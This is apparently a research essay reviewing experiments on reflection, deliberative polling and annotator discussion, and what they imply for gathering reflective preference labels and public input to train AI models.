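1. They read a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided for each one whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms.
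2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the axioms.
3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

All these decisions could affect what people earned. On average, about 85% of people adopted each axiom, but those who did were no less likely to break it than those who didn't. The table shows how they dealt with the conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that left a conflict.

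| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch when an option you rejected is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part that both gambles share is replaced | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
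| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposites of these rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The first and third rows are the most relevant to preference labels. People in the first row are like an annotator who gives two different answers about the same pair, and people in the third are like one whose preferences run in a circle. Most people in both rows wanted to correct their choices. The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which conflicts the researchers provoked, since 194 of the 468 involved a single axiom.

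People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fatigue is part of the reason. The share was 31% at people's first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, which charged people $1 to choose for themselves and produced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A company that asks annotators to review their labels should probably keep the sessions short.

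### Were people trying to please the researchers?

The last row of the table is a check on whether people were merely agreeing with whatever the researchers put in front of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and only about 11% of people adopted these opposite rules. When their choices conflicted with one, they were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices. Still, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts, so some of the revisions in the other rows may also reflect a general tendency to follow rules.

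The check gave a weaker result online. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment with 500 American participants recruited through Prolific, a paid research website, using only the independence axiom and its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed those choices to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for its opposite. Three-quarters of the participants had adopted the axiom and only a quarter had adopted its opposite, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But their revisions alone don't show that they endorsed one more than the other. Many annotators also work online for pay, so these results may be a better guide to what they would do.

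In the online experiment, more reflective people were less likely to defer to the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck measured reflection with a test of questions that have tempting wrong answers. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it.

Benjamin and colleagues used a different check. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance of a further 50% chance of a prize, and another would show a 25% chance of the same prize. In one such comparison, 25% of students chose a particular option on the first kind of screen and 43% chose it on the second.

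When someone's choices differed between screens, the computer displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. It also asked this about many pairs that already matched. The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46.0% of the mismatched pairs so that they matched, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. They also resolved 72.9% of circular preferences.

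The 1.9% shows that the question alone doesn't make people change their answers. It doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because someone with that wish would also leave a matching pair alone. Better evidence comes from one axiom, which requires people to make the same later choice whether or not they turned down a safe investment earlier. The share of mismatches on this axiom hardly changed, from 13.9% at the start to 14.2% at the end. Participants trying to please the researchers would presumably have removed these mismatches as well.

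The second session also showed whether reconsidering led people to stable answers or only removed mismatches. Among students who saw the same sums of money two to four weeks apart, 72.5% of first answers were the same in both sessions. After the students had reconsidered in both sessions, 77.7% were the same. Reconsidering therefore made answers only a little more stable, even though it had removed nearly two-thirds of the students' mismatches by the end of the second session.

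In 46% of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms. The difference matters to a company collecting labels, because the review corrected a label in the first case and created a new preference in the second.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of the random part of people's choices fell by about 70%, while their average willingness to take risks showed no clear change. If labels on AI answers behaved the same way, a review would seldom reverse a majority and would mostly remove noise, which would make the reward gaps between answers larger.

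### Why Slovic and Tversky got a different result

On the independence axiom, the results of Slovic and Tversky's *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* and Nielsen and Rehbeck's paper are closer than citations sometimes suggest. The first is sometimes cited as evidence that people reject the axiom on reflection, and the second as evidence that they accept it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants repaired only 34% of their conflicts with the axiom. In the larger repeat of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, 53% of the people who had broken the axiom obeyed it after reading the argument in its favour. The total number obeying it didn't change because a similar number of people moved the other way after reading the argument against it.

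Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask people to reconsider choices that followed an axiom they had adopted, so the design left little room for people to move from consistent choices to inconsistent ones. Benjamin and colleagues did ask people about choices that already matched, but gave them no reason to make those choices differ. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that starting from abstract rules and confronting people with arguments about their choices both involve some "education" or "preaching". It also counts only a handful of experiments that test whether axiom violations are mistakes.

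The same bias could easily get into training data. Suppose a company's guidelines favour direct answers, and the company asks annotators to reconsider only the labels that go against the guidelines. Some annotators will change their labels, and the data will appear to show that people prefer direct answers once they have thought about it. To find out whether they do, the company would also have to show annotators the case against the labels that agree with its guidelines.

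### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Asking annotators to explain a label before they confirm it can make their judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply rated the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam.

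In a 1993 experiment, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, after asking some of them to list reasons for their preferences. Those who listed reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students. Wilson's explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit. This would favor the humorous posters, because it is easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a Monet is appealing.

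The jam experiment is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because students can reasonably like different jams than experts do. The poster experiment used a much better standard, the students' own later satisfaction, but it was small.

The narrower claim that giving reasons hurts some kinds of judgment and helps others has held up better. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that it made people worse at a task that called for intuition and better at one that called for analysis. Benjamin and colleagues describe a similar division in their review of earlier research, with benefits in areas such as classroom mathematics and harm in decisions that depend on feelings. They found only two papers on reasons and risky choices. In both, writing down reasons made people less sensitive to wording, such as whether a question described lives saved or lives lost. The effect of wording disappeared in one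 paper and shrank in the other.

Asking for reasons therefore seems safer when an annotator is checking a medical answer than when she is comparing two poems. She might favour the poem with regular rhymes because rhyme is easy to give as a reason. A company can also ask whether she stands by a label without asking why, as most of the gamble experiments did. The experiment with secretly swapped answers is another reason not to rely much on explanations people write after choosing.

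### Reconsidering in conversation with an AI

Blair, Larson and Law built Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that questions people about their judgments and then tries to predict those judgments. They report the same two experiments in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) and, more briefly, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

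In the first experiment, 21 people watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of four orchards, picking apples and sometimes collecting rubbish. Each orchard had a different owner. The participants had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. It worked as follows:

1. The system sorted a large pool of recordings into groups of similar ones and picked the most typical recording from each group, so that the person saw a range of behaviour.
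2. The person said whether the farmer was respectful in each recording and explained why in one to three sentences.
3. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others. It might guess that the person cared about whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and ask whether stealing apples or picking up rubbish mattered too.
4. The person replied, and could go back and redo the earlier judgments.
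5. The system found the recording it was least sure about and asked the person to judge that one as well.

The system measured its uncertainty by comparing the probabilities that a language model gave to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these probabilities are p and q, the uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|, which is highest when they are equal.

The result was a reward model for one person that needed no training in the usual sense. A language model received the whole conversation and a text description of a new recording, then predicted whether that person would call the farmer respectful. In the second experiment, nine people judged whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in accidents that would harm different people or animals. All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo in Canada.

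After the conversation, each person labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the predictions and the other 30 to train small conventional neural networks for comparison. The table shows how often each method predicted the person's label correctly. For the farmer, the figure is the average of the accuracies on "respectful" and "disrespectful" cases, so guessing would score 50%.

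| Prediction based on | Farmer (21 people) | Car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 68% | 65% |
| The person's explanations without the reflective part | 59% | 53% |
| 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The reflective part of the conversation added 9 points for the farmer (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points for the car (4 to 27). For the farmer, this made the conversation the best method. People disagreed a lot about what respect meant, and the pooled labels predicted no better than chance.

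For the car, ordinary labels did much better than the conversation and were quicker to collect. The conversation took 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 cases took 12, so 30 labels would have taken about 7. But the networks in the table received a neat list of each accident's features. When a network had to learn from pictures instead, one person's 30 labels gave 67%, about the same as the conversation. The system also used language models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, and current ones might get more out of what people said.

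These figures measure prediction, not whether the conversation changed anyone's mind. Blair and colleagues collected the 50 labels only after the conversation, so they cannot report how often people switched. However, 7 of the 21 people in the farmer experiment and 1 of the 9 in the car experiment chose to redo their earlier judgments, which is indirect evidence that some changed their minds. In interviews, several people said their idea of respect had developed during the session, and some credited the system's suggestions. Others said they had used the same rules throughout.

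Predictions for the car improved even though only one person revised anything. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection can help people communicate their preferences even when those preferences stay the same. The improvement may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the language model had more text about each person in the full conversation than in the version without reflection. No comparison group wrote the same amount without being prompted to reflect.

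Higher accuracy could even be a sign that the system had influenced people. If the system suggests that stealing apples matters, and a person adopts that standard to label 50 cases, the labels become easier for the system to predict. Collecting labels before and after the conversation, with a comparison group, would show how much the conversation changed them, but not whether the change was an improvement.

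*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that matter far more to the participants. It recruited 128 people facing a major life decision, who wrote down their thoughts alone and then discussed them with one of two chatbots for at least ten turns. One chatbot tracked whether a person was concentrating on feelings, outside circumstances or past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected. People who used it combined these considerations more in their writing and felt better supported in reflecting. The researchers never asked participants to decide, so this study also leaves unknown whether the conversations changed what they would have chosen.

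## What does a deliberative poll change?

In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a random sample of the public the same questions before and after they study the issues and discuss them with one another. The studies of conversations with an AI did not include this before-and-after comparison.

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the method, claims that the second set of answers shows what the whole public would think if it had enough time to consider the issues, balanced information and a chance to talk with people who see things differently. If the claim is right, a few hundred people could supply reflective judgments on behalf of millions.

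### From the first survey to the second

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers survey a random sample before anyone has seen any material.
2. They write a briefing with the case for and against each proposal. A committee whose members hold different views checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups that the organisers have put together at random. Moderators take each group through the arguments on both sides and keep their own opinions to themselves.
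4. Each group agrees on questions, and panels of experts who disagree with each other answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original questions again, in confidence.
6. A control group answers both surveys but receives no briefing and joins no discussion.

A deliberative poll collects a separate answer from each person, as annotation does, with no vote or joint statement. In a citizens' jury, a better-known format, up to about two dozen people try to agree on a recommendation.

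### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States gathered in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Another 844 formed the control group. Participants spent the weekend in groups of about 13, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), both before and after.

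Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties at the start. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the rating scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. The table shows average ratings for six of the 26.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
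| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
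| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Some of these shifts are very large for opinion research. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%. If 79% and 40% were the shares of annotators who preferred one chatbot answer to another, the learned reward gap between the two answers would go from +1.32 to −0.41.

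The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues count 20 of these changes as statistically significant when compared with the control group, which hardly changed. The parties did not always move towards the middle. On the newborns' bond, both became more opposed, and the gap narrowed because Democrats, who had been more supportive, shifted more. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party after the weekend, with ratings rising from about 20 to about 33 to 35 on a 100-point scale.

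People who started at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 proposals. Some moderation was almost inevitable, since someone at 10 can only stay there or move down, but they moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same extremes.

Fishkin attributes the Republican shift on immigration to what participants learned in the discussions (Colorado Politics, 2026). He says many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, then learned that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. These facts addressed the participants' own concerns, which may be why they had more effect than correct figures for the number of immigrants did in the earlier experiments. But participants also heard about one another's undocumented relatives and acquaintances, which may explain part of the shift.

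### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the long-term effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared them with the control group.

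Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. They consider it natural that people later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good reply for a government that wants a recommendation, but it is less reassuring for an AI company that trains a lasting model on the participants' answers.

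It also matters why people went back to their earlier views. If they forgot good arguments, their answers at the end of the weekend were probably better, but if the mood of the weekend had swayed them, their later answers may better reflect their own views. Researchers could investigate this by asking participants which of their Dallas answers they still endorse.

One difference remained in October 2020, when participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which people who had deliberated followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions.

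The size of the difference remains hard to explain. A 24-point difference in the margin is about 12 points of Biden's share, and the researchers attribute only about 2 points to the change in policy views over the weekend. They found no sign that selective dropout was responsible. They also used the control group to predict participants' votes from their first-survey answers. The predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated Biden's support among those slightly to the left of centre. So the groups' different starting points don't seem to explain the whole difference, although a model can adjust only for differences the survey measured.

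### People who trade places

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured whether people trade places in how much they support a proposal. For example, Ana might support it more than Ben does before the discussion but less than he does afterward. Neither the net shift nor the switch rate captures this kind of change.

Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of people. It is the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who switch, so it runs from 1 (no pair switches) to −1 (every pair does). In the invented examples below, four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion.

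| Ratings afterwards, in the same order of people | Switch rate | Net shift | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 100% | +2 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 4, 8 | 50% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 100% | 0 | −1 |

Goyal and colleagues analysed two online deliberative polls in which software managed the small-group discussions. The organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the surveys. The 2022 poll, about virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. A smaller poll in 2023 was about generative AI.

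In the 2022 poll, the median tau across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. This means about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with about 65% after merely answering the survey twice. In 2023 the figures were about 66% and 69%. Deliberation lowered tau on 110 of the 115 questions in the two polls, but it caused only two or three more pairs in every hundred to switch order.

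Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened anyway, so a company that measured switching after a discussion would badly need a comparison group.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of going along with the group. People may have done so, but we can't use tau to distinguish reconsideration from carelessness, because someone who is tired after hours of discussion and answers the second survey at random will also change rank relative to many others. A tau of 1 doesn't imply conformity either, since everyone might have learned the same relevant fact and adjusted by the same amount.

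The control groups also help show whether deliberation softens extreme opinions. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly high ratings tended to fall and low ratings tended to rise when people were asked again. Completely random answers would score about 0.71 on this measure. In 2022, participants scored 0.591 and controls scored 0.582, so almost all of the apparent softening came from asking twice.

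Deliberation had a clearer effect on disagreement, increasing it on some questions and reducing it on others. In 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions among participants, but on only 2 among the controls.

### Reading, listening and talking

A deliberative poll combines a briefing, conversations, expert panels and a weekend away from home. If the briefing caused most of the change in participants' opinions, a company could send its annotators the reading instead of gathering them for a weekend.

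A poll near New Haven, Connecticut, described in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), tested this by varying the order of topics. All participants read a briefing on two local issues: whether to expand an airport, and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial developments. Half the groups discussed the airport first, and the rest discussed tax sharing first. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, when each person had read about both issues but discussed only one.

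According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, people who discussed tax sharing changed their opinions of it dramatically, while those who only received the briefing did not change theirs at all. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

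Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, a study of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of deliberation happens in people's heads before they start debating.

The two results are compatible, since listening to experts and thinking about what they said could have produced much of the effect in both cases. The New Haven sessions included questions to experts as well as small-group discussion, and the researchers measured their combined effect. Citizens' juries usually hear from expert witnesses during the information phase. The New Haven result does suggest that handing people a briefing isn't enough, perhaps because many of them don't read it carefully. The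 Dutch choice questionnaire dealt with that problem without any discussion.

To examine what happens within the conversations, Goyal and colleagues had language models code 6,232 statements from a 2021 online deliberation among 617 people at American colleges and universities. The models recorded whether each statement supported the proposal, whether it was new to the discussion and how well the speaker justified it.

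Average support for a proposal in a group's statements was scored from 0 (all opposed) to 2 (all in favour). A group that scored one point higher moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 opinion scale. People who said nothing about the proposal also moved with their group, by about 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when they said something new.

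This is weaker evidence that good reasons persuade people than it sounds. The models scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being representative. There was also no control group. People who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would have spoken in favour of their new position, so their statements would appear to have caused the change.

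### Do discussions push groups to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that group discussion can cause group polarization, in which people end up further in the direction they were already leaning. A group that leans towards a proposal will mention more arguments for it than against it, and members who want the others' approval will move with the majority.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers report that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. Confidential answers, which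 deliberative polls use to limit social pressure, may therefore not be enough to prevent this shift.

These groups were like-minded, but a deliberative poll mixes people at random and gives them both sides of the argument. Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to their unusual setting and materials.

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and colleagues tested this on 21 deliberative polls. They looked at each small group's opinions on each issue, for a total of 2,601 cases. They reasoned that if people mainly conform, the members of most groups should become more alike in their views, move towards the nearer end of the scale and adopt the views of their more privileged members. If people weigh the arguments, each of these shifts should happen about half the time.

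| Change within the group | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Members' opinions became more alike | 59.5% |
| The average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% |
| The average moved towards the initial views of male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7–48.5% |

The changes were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 away from the extreme it started closer to. Discussion may explain little of the modest tendency for views to become more alike, because the control groups in the online polls, who didn't talk to anyone, also converged on nearly every question.

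This is good evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely push groups to extremes. But random changes of opinion would also produce figures close to 50%, so it isn't good evidence that participants weigh the arguments well. Research on other kinds of discussion is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, in which roughly half found that deliberation increased polarization and half found that it reduced it.

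An AI company that wanted its annotators to discuss difficult cases would have to pay attention to who takes part. If it recruits mostly young graduates from one city, even random assignment will produce like-minded groups, and their discussions could resemble those in Boulder more than those in Dallas.

### Attendance, organisers and independence

Few people want to spend a weekend discussing tax policy with strangers. Of the 1,032 people the New Haven researchers interviewed, 133 took part, and each was paid $200. If those who come are unusually curious or open-minded, their changes of opinion are weak evidence of what everyone else would think after deliberating.

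In America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls. The two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and they were almost equally willing to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. These similarities make the comparison between the groups more credible. But both groups came from a panel of people who had already agreed to answer surveys, so the check can't show whether they resembled people who refuse.

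The organisers also have a great deal of influence, since they choose the proposals, the arguments in the briefing and the experts. More than 90% of participants in America in One Room strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but participants could notice a pushy moderator much more easily than the omission of an argument they had never heard. On average, opinion moved left on four of the five topics and right on the economy, so the organisers clearly didn't push everything in one direction. A stricter test would be to give each random half of the sample a briefing written by a different committee and see whether both halves reach similar conclusions.

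*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a blog post, argues that discussion itself is the problem because it destroys the independence of people's judgments. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that 13 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 77% of the time. If they all follow the same person, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The post therefore recommends giving people balanced arguments and evidence but not letting them confer.

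Condorcet's calculation applies only to questions with a right answer, and it doesn't account for the possibility that discussion makes each person more likely to find that answer. If discussion raised everyone's chance from 60% to 80%, the group would do better than a majority vote of 13 independent people at 60%, even if its members all ended up agreeing.

Even when a question has no right answer, the loss of independence makes each label less informative. If discussion creates a correlation ρ between the answers of people in the same group, n labels from a group of n are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 13 people and a correlation of 0.1, the 13 labels are worth about 6 independent ones, and the weekend itself is an additional cost.

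### Adding a missing viewpoint

If groups drift because nobody argues for the other side, an AI could supply the missing arguments. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 master's students in the Netherlands. Groups of four discussed two climate policies in an online chatroom: requiring homeowners to make their houses more energy-efficient, and building more wind farms in the North Sea.

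Every two and a half minutes, the chat paused for an AI to contribute. In one session, the AI compared the conversation with typical viewpoints drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people. It described a viewpoint missing from the conversation, then presented objections from that viewpoint with supporting evidence. In the other session, the AI summarised what the group agreed on and suggested a compromise.

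Fewer students moved in the direction their group had initially leaned when the AI added missing viewpoints, and most of these groups became more moderate. Two of the four groups became more extreme when the AI looked for common ground. The largest shift was in a group where three of the four students had opposed the policy from the start. A summary of what such a group agrees on will mostly repeat the majority's view, which may be why this group became more extreme.

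Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive rather than conclusive, and four groups are far too few to rule out chance. No group held a discussion without an AI, so it is unclear whether the missing viewpoints hindered students or the search for common ground helped them.

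## Has deliberation been used to produce feedback for AI models?

Some researchers and AI companies have used deliberation to produce feedback by letting annotators argue about individual labels, and others by asking the public how chatbots should behave. The best-known annotator experiments recorded people's answers before and after the argument, but none of them involved chatbot responses. Of the five public projects described below, all of which were about chatbots, only one asked people the same questions twice.

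### Annotators who argue

The annotator experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, showed workers a sentence and asked whether it implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The guidelines were trickier than they sound. Someone who holds national office counts as having lived in that country, for instance, but someone who merely works in a place does not count as having lived there. Workers took three steps:

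1. Answer true or false.
2. Explain the answer in writing.
3. Read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, then keep or change their own.

Workers who only took the first step were right 59% of the time, and those who took all three were right 71% of the time. The second group had already reached 66% before reading any opposing arguments, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. Perhaps they were more careful because they knew they would have to explain their answers. Explaining their reasons had made students worse at rating jam, but these workers were applying written rules, which is a more analytical task. Drapeau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that different kinds of people stayed to the end in the two groups.

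Workers switched answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a better-written one by the researchers. But the switches prompted by the researchers' arguments were not detectably more likely to end on the right answer. In an early version of the system, almost as many people switched away from a right answer after reading a bad argument as switched to one after reading a good argument. A high switch rate therefore doesn't show that the labels have improved.

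Arguing can correct mistakes that most workers share, which collecting more votes can't do. Most workers made the same mistakes on these sentences, so ordinary voting never got above 65% accuracy, however many people voted. MicroTalk reached 84% for the same money because a worker who understood the rule could convince the others. That figure comes from a version that kept only workers who wrote relatively complex explanations. When three of the four researchers tried this filter again in a later project, it had little effect.

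The later project, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), replaced the written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. Workers' accuracy on the same kind of sentence rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when they read a single argument. On a word puzzle, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, although only 12 people took part.

In one practice puzzle, the player has to find a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" goes with "suit", but a business can be a corporation. "Knot" goes with "tie", but a knot is a unit of speed. The answer is "card". Once someone points this out, there is little left to argue about. Chen and colleagues had checked in advance that every puzzle had one best answer, and workers earned a bonus if they held that answer at the end of a chat.

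Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested whether discussion itself improves accuracy. Some workers reconsidered their answers alone, some reconsidered after seeing how others had answered, and some discussed the case in groups of two or three. Only discussion made workers significantly more accurate on the sentences about people and places. The two comparison groups had 24 and 26 members, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

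The same workers also discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic, which often has no clear answer. They could vote for either label or call the case irresolvable. Workers were more likely to remain in disagreement when they thought the case was subjective, the definition was fuzzy or the evidence was contradictory. But they gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have been making sense of their failure to agree.

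Surprisingly, groups were at least as likely to settle disputes about sarcasm as disputes about where someone had lived. The researchers offered a bonus each time the whole group chose the expert answer, which may have encouraged people to agree. Even without a bonus, a group's agreement would be weak evidence that the question had a right answer.

When two workers in one of these groups disagreed with a third, the group settled on the majority's answer about half the time. Otherwise, it stayed divided or moved to the third worker's answer.

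How far these results apply to preference labels depends on whose judgment the labels are supposed to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI selected its InstructGPT annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The paper calls this the extension model because the annotators extend the designers' judgment. A company that works this way can treat its designers' judgments as something like correct answers, and arguments could bring annotators closer to those answers, as they did with the rules about where people had lived.

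If the company instead wants to know what annotators themselves think about confronting a colleague, there is no answer key, and agreement may only reflect who argued better. The obvious experiment is to have annotators choose between two chatbot answers, argue with someone who chose the other one, and then choose again, while a comparison group chooses twice without arguing. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

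### Asking the public

The five public projects differ in how much thinking they asked of people and in what happened to the results.

| Project | Before answering, people… | It recorded… | Same questions before and after? | Did it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum (2023) | read a briefing, talked in small groups and questioned experts | opinions on chatbot policies | Yes, with a control group | No known use |
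| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | read short statements | votes on the statements | No | Yes, in an experimental model |
| Google DeepMind's STELA (2024) | discussed AI answers in focus groups | rules for AI | No | Not in the original study |
| The moral graph (2024) | talked to a chatbot about their values | values, and votes on which were wiser | No | Not in the original study |
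| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | read four AI answers | rankings, reasons and ratings of criteria | No | Indirectly, through written rules |

Meta ran its forum with Stanford as an online deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, reports that participants considered issues such as personalization, chatbots' sources of information and how human-like a chatbot should be. This was the 2023 poll in which deliberation reversed which of two people supported a proposal more in only two or three additional pairs per hundred.

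Arnesen and colleagues note that earlier research found deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI. A sceptic could suspect that the organisers caused this, since Meta benefits if people like chatbots. *Rebuilding Trust?*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, investigates a related possibility, that taking part changes how much people trust the sponsor. Researchers can examine such suspicions using the first survey and the control group. If Meta had surveyed people only after the discussions, nobody could have known whether they were already optimistic beforehand.

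Collective Constitutional AI went further towards training a model but involved much less reflection. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. Participants could add their own statements but didn't discuss them with one another, and their input consisted largely of first reactions. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

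STELA relied more on discussion. Its researchers held focus groups with communities that AI developers often overlook, including African Americans and Latinos in the United States. They turned the conversations into rules, then asked participants to review the rules and say whether they endorsed them. This review didn't show whether the conversations had changed anyone's views.

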